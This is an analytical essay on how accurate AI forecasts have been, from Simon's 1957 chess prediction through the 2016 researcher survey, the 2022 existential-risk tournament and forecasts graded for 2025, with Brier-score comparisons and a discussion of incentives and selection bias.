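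The other joke is that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death, 17% would have fallen that close, so the joke has little support. The joke also implies that older people should expect AI sooner, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation between age and the predicted wait (−0.017).

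The strongest evidence against the predictions is how much they differ. Predicted dates are often fifty years apart, so many of them must be wrong by decades, whenever human-level AI arrives.

### The spreadsheet error

The 2012 paper also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the published dataset had no column recording who was an expert. One column classified the method behind each prediction as one of eight types, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". It listed "expert authority" for 62 predictions, the same as the number of experts in the paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding rested on an error.

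"Expert authority" seems to have meant that a prediction relied on an expert's unexplained judgement. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument, such as the theorist Marcus Hutter, therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who quoted researchers, such as the magazine writer Brad Darrach, could count as an expert. Ray Kurzweil, Jürgen Schmidhuber and three others appeared in both groups, so the paper partly compared people with themselves.

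Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by what people actually worked on:

| Group | AI 10–25 years away | AI at least 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Among predictions made since 2000, AI Impacts found a median date of 2033 for 13 AGI researchers and 2051 for 16 other AI researchers. Both groups are small. Neither date has arrived, so the difference doesn't show which group is more accurate. But a reporter can shift the experts' date by almost two decades by choosing which experts to call. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, and AI Impacts guesses that this kind of selection makes median forecasts around two decades earlier.

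The wide disagreement, the lack of a link with lifespan and the cluster all remain after the correction, although the cluster is much weaker among AI researchers who don't work on AGI. The paper no longer offers any evidence on whether expertise helps.

### People who volunteer a date and people who are asked

Public predictions come only from people who chose to make them, while surveys also include people who would otherwise have said nothing. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. Three of the surveys gave dates 7, 11 and 23 years later than the statements, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the statements. AI Impacts summarises the gap as roughly a decade, which is a high estimate because only three of the seven surveys gave later dates. But speakers may name years later than their own medians, in which case the true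 gap is larger.

The contrast is sharper in the early years of the field. All six predictions from before 1980 in the cleaned collection put AI less than thirty years away. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. Only 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Nearly three-quarters were therefore right not to expect human-level AI by 1992.

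AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* gives that survey's median as fifty years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. The figure is rough because the survey seems to have offered no options between twenty and fifty years.

Muehlhauser read many of the old predictions in their original context and suspects that the optimists wrote more. Most early AI papers don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and a researcher who expected slow progress had little reason to raise the subject. After the disappointments of the early 1970s, researchers became warier. The people who collected the old predictions found only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992.

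He also found that 46 of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. MIRI had ties to the futurists and to the website that published most of the interviews. Collectors with different contacts might have found quite different dates, so the collection can't support the common claim that AI researchers as a whole have always promised AI in twenty years.

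### Simon and Newell's ten years

The best-known early promises come from a speech that Herbert Simon gave in 1957 and published with Allen Newell in 1958. Both were pioneers of AI, and Simon later won the Nobel prize in economics. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the passage. Simon predicted that within ten years:

- a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition";
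- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value";
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The chess prediction is well made because it has a clear event, a deadline in 1967 and a condition for voiding it. It lacks only a probability. It failed because IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. Simon noted that he had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*.

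The other three predictions depend on words that a judge would have to interpret. Colton (2007), writing four decades after the deadline, still had to examine what counts as a discovery in pure mathematics before he could assess the prediction about a theorem. The prediction about music required "considerable aesthetic value", and Simon said in the same speech that a computer at the University of Illinois was already composing pieces that a competent judge found "aesthetically interesting". Critics could disagree about how far apart those two standards are. Somebody could have counted psychological theories in 1967, but the prediction allowed a theory to be a statement about programs as well as a program, and Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out that Simon's view of programs as theories was unusual.

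The speech also contains a much larger claim, that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Because this claim has no deadline, no one can ever show that it failed or count it in Simon's record. People remember him instead for his chess prediction, which did not come true by its deadline.

The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once in his *Letter to the Editor*, which offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism": "Never make negative predictions." Simon and Newell's reply, also titled *Letter to the Editor* (1958), summed up his charges as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and answered them one by one. Bellman's doubts about the chess prediction proved right for that decade, as did those of Hans Berliner, a chess expert who later wrote chess programs. In a memoir quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*,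 Berliner recalls that he laughed at the prediction because the program behind it had never played a tournament game and had serious weaknesses.

Simon always stood by his four predictions. In an email exchange (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. He told Berliner that such predictions were important because they galvanised the field towards certain goals. That may be true, but it defends the speech as a way of setting targets rather than as a forecast. The speech's prediction of a computer chess champion by 1967 was thirty years early.

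Simon also wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which is often quoted as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser doubts that Simon was predicting human-level AI, because the passage goes on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. Read literally, the sentence about capability was still wrong in 1980. The context does more to defend Simon's forecast about employment than his forecast about machines, because a person can have a comparative advantage in a task that a machine does better, if the machine is more valuable elsewhere.

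The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful. In 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, meaning one far better than any person at all intellectual activities. His prediction has an event, a deadline and a rough probability. It failed, so his Brier score is 0.36 if he meant 60% and 0.90 if he meant 95%. He also changed his dates. In 1962 he guessed that such a machine would bring explosive progress in 1978, and in 1970 he expected the machine itself around 1994, give or take ten years.

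### The quotation that Minsky denied

In 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at Stanford. Darrach quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. That set a deadline of 1978, and writers have cited the prediction ever since as proof of how wrong experts can be.

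Minsky denied saying it. He wrote a long rebuttal at the time, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Muehlhauser gives good reasons to distrust the article. A Stanford researcher who had spent much time with Darrach said that many of its quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that Shakey could explore the moon for months without instructions, although it could barely travel down a straight corridor.

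Minsky's own account also has a weakness. He recalled that around 1970 he shared his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981, after the disappointments of the 1970s.

A grader should leave the doubtful quotation out of Minsky's record and use what he published himself. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, that deadline passed in 1997, when few people would have called the problem substantially solved. In 1961 he said that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", which no outcome could contradict. People probably prefer the doubtful quotation because it gives definite years and a vivid description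 of the machine. McCarthy's range also gives definite years, but it is so wide that almost nothing could have counted against it before 2370.

### Deadlines that fell in 2025

Recent claims have much shorter deadlines. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review on the forum LessWrong, judges twelve predictions about 2025, including one of her own. Six of them show the range:

| Who and when | Prediction | Stated confidence | Taylor's verdict |
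|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | "probably" | Mostly false |
| Aidan McLau, 2024 | An OpenAI "o-series" model solves a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 2025 | 60% | False |
| Dario Amodei, 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code in three to six months | none | False in the relevant sense |
| @chatgpt21, 2025 | A score of 75% on the test Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year | none | False; the best score she cites is 37.2% |
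| Gary Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than four of a list of tasks by the end of the year | none | Correct |
| Taylor, 2023 | Some word puzzle that is easy for people still defeats AI | "probably" | False |

Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made his forecast in March 2025, so the longer deadline fell in September. He said "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" without specifying whose code or how to measure it. Suppose that at one company AI produces 900 of every 1,000 lines, while the programmers write the 100 hardest and spend most of their week checking the rest. AI's share of the code is 90% measured by lines, but it might be 20% measured by hours of work saved. Taylor rejects line counts as a measure, but she chose her standard after the deadline, just as a defender of Amodei could choose the company with the highest figure.

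In March 2025, "the code" plainly meant code in general, including code from firms that hardly used AI. Taylor's verdict is probably right on that reading, whatever the figure was at the most advanced companies. A company that makes such a forecast about its own work also holds the records needed to check it, as with OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern.

Musk became more confident even as he predicted something harder. In 2024 he predicted that AI would "probably" pass any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said that digital superintelligence, which he defined as AI "smarter than any human at anything", might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure". A forecaster can honestly keep moving a date, but one whose median is always one year away gives each miss a 50% chance, and five misses in a row would have only a 3% chance. If "for sure" means 99% and no such AI exists at the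 end of 2026, the Brier score is 0.98, almost the worst possible.

McLau's prediction failed as completely as Musk's, but because he gave it a 60% probability, readers can calculate its Brier score, which is 0.36. Simply marking it "false" would not distinguish him from someone who had been certain.

Dated warnings of danger are rarer in the review and harder to judge. In 2025 Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, asked when AI would have capabilities that *could* cause a very serious incident, with hundreds of deaths or billions in damage, and answered that it "seems to be this year". Taylor marks this "likely false" because she sees no strong sign that it came true. But a capability can exist without anyone using it, so a year without such an incident doesn't disprove his prediction, though it would have disproved a prediction that the incident would happen.

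### Sceptics by the same standard

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, made a checkable prediction, with a list of tasks, a maximum number that AI would be able to do, and a deadline. He deserves full credit for getting it right, but it wasn't a difficult prediction, because by Taylor's account AI could perhaps do one task on the list by the end of the year, several fewer than his maximum. He added that he "wouldn't be shocked" if AI had reliably solved none of them, which no result could have refuted. His prediction that domestic robots in 2026 will be "all demo and very little product" has a date but no figure for "very little".

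Marcus's hit and Musk's miss aren't independent, since both depended on how fast AI improved in 2025.

Dated sceptical predictions can also fail. In 2023, Taylor expected that AI would still struggle with certain word puzzles, such as writing twenty words with a set number of repetitions. She marked herself wrong and admitted that she had underestimated progress. The State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would trail off for lack of a market, and now calls that its worst recent miss.

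In 1963 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that he did not expect "too much in the way of spectacular results" from simulated networks of nerve cells "within the next decade or two", unless knowledge of the brain advanced greatly. He seems to have been right, since funding for such research had dwindled to almost nothing by the early 1970s. In the same article he expected "remarkable advances" in the rival method of programming by rules of thumb. A grader would have to decide what "spectacular" and "remarkable" mean, and should interpret both equally strictly.

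Some sceptics make predictions without a deadline. Andrew Ng, a well-known AI researcher, said in 2025 that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can was "still decades away or longer". If it arrives in 2028, he will have been wrong, but he set no date after which his prediction would count as right.

### Two running scorecards

Taylor judged one of the twelve predictions "correct", one "partially correct", and ten some form of "false". Nine of the ten false predictions overestimated AI, and one, her own, underestimated it. These results don't give a general success rate for AI predictions. Taylor calls her collection a convenience sample and points out that people who make striking claims about the near future are more likely to think AI will soon be impressive. Experts and forecasters surveyed about the same period mostly underestimated progress. This difference fits the older data,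 in which people who volunteered dates were more optimistic than people who were asked for them.

Benaich's scorecard is better for judging a single source because it covers every prediction the report has made. The State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits count as half, and 67% if they count in full.

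The treatment of partial hits can move the result by 19 points, and the authors decide which predictions get that label. They acknowledge this and ask readers to treat partial hits "with appropriate suspicion". In the latest round, the five partial hits raised the score from 20% to 45%. Outside grading would be worth having, because a good record is useful to an investor who wants founders and clients to trust his judgement. The authors do make cheating harder by publishing a reason for every verdict and never editing the original wording.

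In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, the report scored 75% on what companies would do and 63% on research, with half credit for partly correct predictions. It scored only 38% on investment and 38% on geopolitics, but each of those two scores is based on four predictions.

Many of the missed predictions were too early. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, although chips were central to American export controls by 2022. Its 2023 prediction that somebody would spend over $1 billion training one model also missed its deadline and was later "overtaken by events". The report kept both as misses, because "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Simon's chess prediction is also a miss by this rule.

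### What 33 hits out of 69 can't show

The report argues that 48% is better than it looks, since most of its predictions concern unusual events. That is plausible. Its 33 hits would be remarkable if the average prediction had only a 20% chance of coming true, which would make about 14 hits likely, but disappointing if the average chance was 60%, which would make about 41 likely. The report gave no probabilities in advance, so readers can't tell which case is closer.

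Three invented forecasters with the same 33 hits show what is missing. For simplicity, count everything else as a miss.

| What the forecaster said | Hits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 48% every time | 33 of 69 | 0.25 |
| 90% every time | 33 of 69 | 0.43 |
| 80% for those that came true, 20% for the rest | 33 of 69 | 0.04 |

A list of predictions can't show whether a forecaster was well calibrated unless it states how confident she was in each one. The same hit rate could come from a forecaster who knew how uncertain she was, one who was badly overconfident, or one who could tell likely events from unlikely ones.

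A reader who knows nothing else about one of Benaich's next predictions can still use his hit rate as a starting estimate, which gives it about a 48% chance of fully coming true. But this works only for predictions that resemble the old ones, and his undefined "AGI 2027" is not much like a forecast about a company's next product.

### Does a history of missed dates justify ignoring new ones?

The record supports some doubt about dated forecasts of AI, though readers who know the story of Simon's chess champion often go further and conclude that such forecasts are worthless. Every forecast of human-level AI whose date passed before 2012 failed, and so did most of the boldest claims about 2025. On that record alone, it is reasonable to give a low probability to a new promise that superintelligence will arrive next year.

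The history is nevertheless a poor sample of AI predictions. AGIRecord, an anonymous online register of them, includes Simon and Newell's chess forecast with a field headed "Why it is considered incorrect", which would not apply to a correct prediction. A collection of failures is evidence that people have been wrong, but we can't use it to work out how often, because it leaves out the successes.

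Collectors can also lose predictions, less obviously, by recording opinions that AI will arrive *before* some date while ignoring opinions that it will arrive *after* one. AI Impacts (2015) warns against this and finds that an earlier version of the MIRI collection had this fault. Suppose one person said in 1990 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1995, and another said that it wouldn't happen before 2010. It happened in 1997, so the first was wrong by two years and the second by thirteen. A collector who looks for promises would find only the first prediction.

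Lists of dated predictions leave out vague claims. A reader who responds to missed dates by trusting only people who give none will therefore be trusting people with no recorded failures or successes. Simon's four predictions look worse than his remark about "a visible future" only because he said when they could be checked.

A better response is to ask how likely the speaker was to name an early date even if AI were progressing slowly. Researchers have long had reasons to name early dates. In 1982 *Fortune* quoted Patrick Winston, then a leading AI researcher, on the years when money was scarce: "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Founders of AI companies now have a similar incentive on a larger scale. A founder who needs billions for data centres before there is revenue to pay for them can raise more if investors believe that AGI is two years away. The founder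 gets the money before the prediction can be checked, and can announce a new date if the first one passes.

The same founder may also know more than his critics, because he sees models before the public does. That is a reason to give his predictions more weight, while his interest in raising money is a reason to give them less. A calculation with invented numbers shows how to weigh the two. A reader gives a 20% chance to very fast progress. A forecaster with nothing to gain would name an early date 60% of the time if progress were fast and 10% of the time if it were slow. If she names one, the reader's probability should rise from 20% to 60%. A founder who is raising money would name an early date 90% of the time if progress were fast and 70% of the time if it were slow, so his early date should raise the reader's probability only from 20% to about 24%.

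By this reasoning, the founder's statement is weak evidence of fast progress, but it isn't evidence of slow progress. He would be much more informative if he told investors that AGI was fifteen years away, because saying so would be against his interest. Other speakers have incentives too. A critic may win readers by dismissing every claim, and someone who warns of disaster may want governments to act in time. How far incentives shift predicted dates isn't well known. AI Impacts estimates that the dates in public statements are too early by less than a decade. An error of that size hardly matters for a forecast of 2070, but it could be longer than the whole lead time of a forecast for next year.

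Bets can show how strongly people believe their own dated predictions. In 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, an AI researcher, bet that within five years AI could produce number theory papers good enough for a leading mathematics journal, for no more than $100,000 each. He took odds of three to one in his favour, so the bet makes sense for him if he thinks the chance is above 25%. Another pair made a $1,000 bet on whether AI will have generated any interesting mathematical research by 31 December 2030, and named a person to decide. People who bet can still be wrong, and some may risk a small stake for the publicity. But readers can work out from the odds the lowest confidence that would justify the bet, and the loser has to pay even after revising the predicted date.

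## The record of surveys and forecasting tournaments

People who make bets or public promises choose their own questions, but the organisers of a survey or tournament ask everyone the same ones and keep the answers that turned out badly. Graders have now assessed four such sets of AI forecasts: a 2016 survey of researchers, a 2022 tournament, an online survey about 2025, and an expert panel that began in 2025 and is still running.

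### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

In 2016 AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. For each task, the researchers gave the number of years until it had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to. Levermore (2023) graded the median answers six and a half years later. Because the definition allows a year for the work, he checked which tasks the researchers had expected to be feasible within 5.5 years.

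He judged that AI had passed ten of the milestones. The researchers had expected about nine.

| Researchers' probability | Milestones | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 4 | 0 |
| 10–49% | 20 | 6 |
| 50–89% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 1 |

Levermore calculated a Brier score of 0.21 after rounding each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90%, except the lowest four, which he rounded up to 10%. He worried that this rounding was unfair to the researchers, but it made little difference. Drawing straight lines between their three dates and reading off the probability at 5.5 years gives a score of 0.22.

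Levermore also calculated how the researchers would have scored with later or earlier forecasts. They would have scored 0.27 with every date 1.5 times further away and 0.29 with every date 1.5 times closer, so they had judged the overall pace well. They were much worse at predicting which milestones AI would reach. Someone who knew only that AI would reach about nine of the 32 milestones, and gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22.

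Levermore saw slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest, because shuffling their forecasts among the milestones at random gave a worse score, 0.31. But he shuffled them only once. The average over all possible shuffles of his rounded forecasts is about 0.27, and most of the researchers' advantage over that average comes from a single milestone, winning the World Series of Poker, which they gave a 90% chance. If AI had not reached that milestone, their advantage would have shrunk from about 0.055 to 0.012.

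Several of his verdicts were also open to dispute. The milestone on Python code, for example, can reasonably be read in two ways. It required a system to write a sorting program when given only a description of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted by a method called quicksort. Levermore counted it as passed because of Codex, OpenAI's programming model. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected that such models had trained on public code, which includes many quicksort programs. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when it does the task, and that the wording would otherwise have been "trained only on".

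Readers also questioned his "yes" on whether AI could transcribe speech in a noisy room, with various accents, as well as a typical person. Others thought he should have said yes to translating as well as a bilingual person or earning high marks for a school essay. He replied that he could find no public case of an essay written entirely by ChatGPT getting high marks, and that a teacher had rated two of its history essays below average.

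These four debatable milestones all had a rounded forecast of 10%, so with 32 questions, changing the verdict on any one of them moves the Brier score by 0.025. If Levermore had rejected the Python and transcription milestones, the researchers would have scored a respectable 0.16. If he had accepted all four, including translation and the essay, they would have scored 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% on every question.

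The word "feasible" caused a different problem, because a grader can't see what a laboratory could have done if it had tried. The researchers' straight-line method gave an 80% chance that AI would beat people at the mobile game *Angry Birds*. Levermore marked that milestone as not passed, and thinks the most likely reason is that no leading laboratory seriously tried.

By the summer of 2026, the dates by which the researchers gave even odds of success had passed for 28 of the 32 milestones, so a new grader would have far more forecasts to check.

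### The researchers' date for human-level machines

The same survey asked about HLMI, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers who were asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50% gave a median of 2056, forty years away. But when AI Impacts asked others for the chance that HLMI would exist in forty years, the median answer was 30%. Levermore found that asking for a probability also made some of the milestones seem further off, though less consistently than AI Impacts had suggested. Of the ten questions he compared, the probability version made AI seem further off in five, closer in two and no different in three.

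AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023 with nearly identical questions. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 researchers answered the third survey in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which combines both ways of asking, gives a median date for HLMI of 2061 in the first survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The median moved one year earlier between the first two surveys, which were six years apart, and thirteen years earlier between the last two, which were about a year apart. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys.

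A sudden change in forecasts after a surprise can be reasonable, but this one is harder to excuse because in 2022 the researchers still thought several of the milestones were about five years away, and ChatGPT reached some of them within months. One reader of Levermore's grading concluded that the 2016 group had probably been lucky. After a quick look at the 2022 answers, Levermore agreed that the researchers seemed poorly informed about recent work across the field.

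They did no better on mathematics. Todd reports a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one, although mathematicians may need years to validate the proof. Assuming a constant yearly chance, the researchers' median implies only about a 4% probability of a solution so soon.

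### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. It offered the 169 superforecasters and subject experts who took part rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that persuaded others. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* grades forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Those 38 questions concern AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

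The participants did badly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI systems went on to achieve.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
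| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Giving each of these results a 50% chance would have beaten both groups' forecasts. The experts did less badly. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of about 65, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved. If they count as only two independent results, the factor falls to about 8.

An earlier contest had a similar outcome. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, compared forecasts of benchmark scores with the actual scores from 2021 to 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and some results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", meaning the forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely. Both contests included the MATH benchmark, so the two assessments partly reflect the same mistake.

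Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. The experts were more accurate on AI, but their larger errors on climate technology offset that lead. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

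Specialists expected faster progress than generalists did in both AI and climate technology. Their forecasts were more accurate than the generalists' in AI but less accurate in climate technology. The two groups of specialists were mostly different people, so the same people's optimism doesn't explain both results. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be a field where that made their forecasts more accurate.

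### Trend lines as rivals

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with those of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants didn't beat either algorithm. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change algorithm, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm.

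The mix of questions explains part of this apparently poor result for human judgement. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and those are easy for an algorithm to predict.

For AI forecasts, a continued trend is a tougher baseline than "no change", but someone has to decide what the trend is. Suppose the best score on a benchmark has gone from 2% to 4% to 8% over the past year. If it keeps gaining four points every six months, it will be 16% a year from now. If it keeps doubling, it will be 32%. Todd says that in his own forecasts he made the mistake of treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to one from 10% to 12%, when it is closer to one from 10% to 20%. Doubling can't continue indefinitely, because scores can't exceed 100%.

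The choice of which period to extrapolate from also matters. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster trend continued.

Even a forecaster who picks the right trend can guess too low if growth accelerates. At the end of 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualised revenue of about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected AI companies' revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion. A year later, the combined figure for those two companies and xAI was $30.4 billion.

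### Does short-term accuracy carry over?

The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whose views on long-term risk deserved more trust. If the people who forecast the next three years well also agreed about the danger of human extinction by 2100, that would be a reason to listen to them. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of risk by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants held no distinctive view of those risks.

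The best short-term forecasters disagree with one another about as much as everyone else does, so a reader can't settle the argument by asking what they think. Short-term skill may still be useful for long-term questions, but nobody can rule that in or out without knowing the right answers about 2100.

The institute could also have missed a weak correlation between skill and some view of risk. A participant's score on 38 questions is partly luck, which lowers the measured correlation. If the true correlation were 0.2 and half the variation in scores came from luck, the institute would expect to measure about 0.14. With 169 people, chance alone quite often produces correlations of up to 0.15 in either direction, so 0.14 wouldn't stand out.

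Using only the AI questions wouldn't solve the problem. Since all four benchmark results came in high, anyone who expected fast progress would score well on them. People who expect fast progress may also be more worried about its consequences. A correlation between accuracy and worry would then mostly reflect a belief in fast progress that happened to be right for three years.

Levermore also looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are good long-term ones, and found none in either direction. The next tournament questions settle in 2030. They include the date of the first publicly known advanced AI, the share of people in rich countries who are in the workforce, and the share of American output from software and information services. Researchers will then be able to check whether the people who did well over three years also did well over eight, though that is still a much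 shorter period than the one to 2100.

### The survey for 2025

AI Digest's survey at the end of 2024 had 421 participants, who came mostly through posts on X and a newsletter. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

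These people expected rapid progress, and progress on benchmarks roughly matched their expectations. The last column shows how many of those who gave an 80% range included the outcome in it.

| Question | When asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that held it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
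| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Of all 906 ranges, 77% contained the outcome. This is limited evidence of excellent calibration, because there were only seven outcomes and everyone who answered a question was judged against the same one.

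The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was also partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% too low among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The combined median was 40%. OpenAI had measured the o3 score itself. When Epoch AI tested the model, its best result was 18.7%, so the later forecasters had started from an inflated number.

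The participants' forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. From the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suspects that many ignored the existing trend. It suspects that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny, but companies did publish them.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. One of those questions, on persuasion, had to be voided. The median forecasts on the other three were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three, so the Brier score of the medians is:

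(0.4² + 0.7² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.2575

Saying 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few for that difference to be meaningful. Even if all three probabilities were exactly right and the questions were independent, three rises had a 12% chance of happening.

A model could meet OpenAI's criteria for a "high" weapons rating in either of two ways: by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, or by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training. Many forecasters argued that a truly new threat was unlikely, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. Their weapons forecasts missed because they underestimated the second route.

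AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* points out that these participants had a median of 2030 for HLMI and were about right on benchmarks, which "naively" suggests that HLMI will arrive around 2030. The qualifier is warranted, because people may expect late HLMI either because they think benchmark scores will rise slowly or because they think high scores don't mean much, and a year of accurate benchmark forecasts doesn't test the second reason. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39).

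### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), surveys computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the first surveys, which covered 339 experts. The panel is due to run for three years, long enough to check many of its shorter-term forecasts while the same people are still answering.

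In a LEAP question about scenarios for AI progress, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge what had happened. It first reported the answers as the experts' own probabilities for the scenarios. After readers objected, it corrected the report and the post that presented it, *Introducing LEAP*.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then scored 33%, matching the median forecast for 2030 almost immediately. The problems on the site change, and later models may score lower on new ones, but the question will still settle at 33% or higher. Todd gives a higher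 figure, 53% by the end of 2025.

A reader of the institute's post noticed that the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five of them, whereas 14% would be about two. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems, so the new model added two to the problems that some AI could solve.

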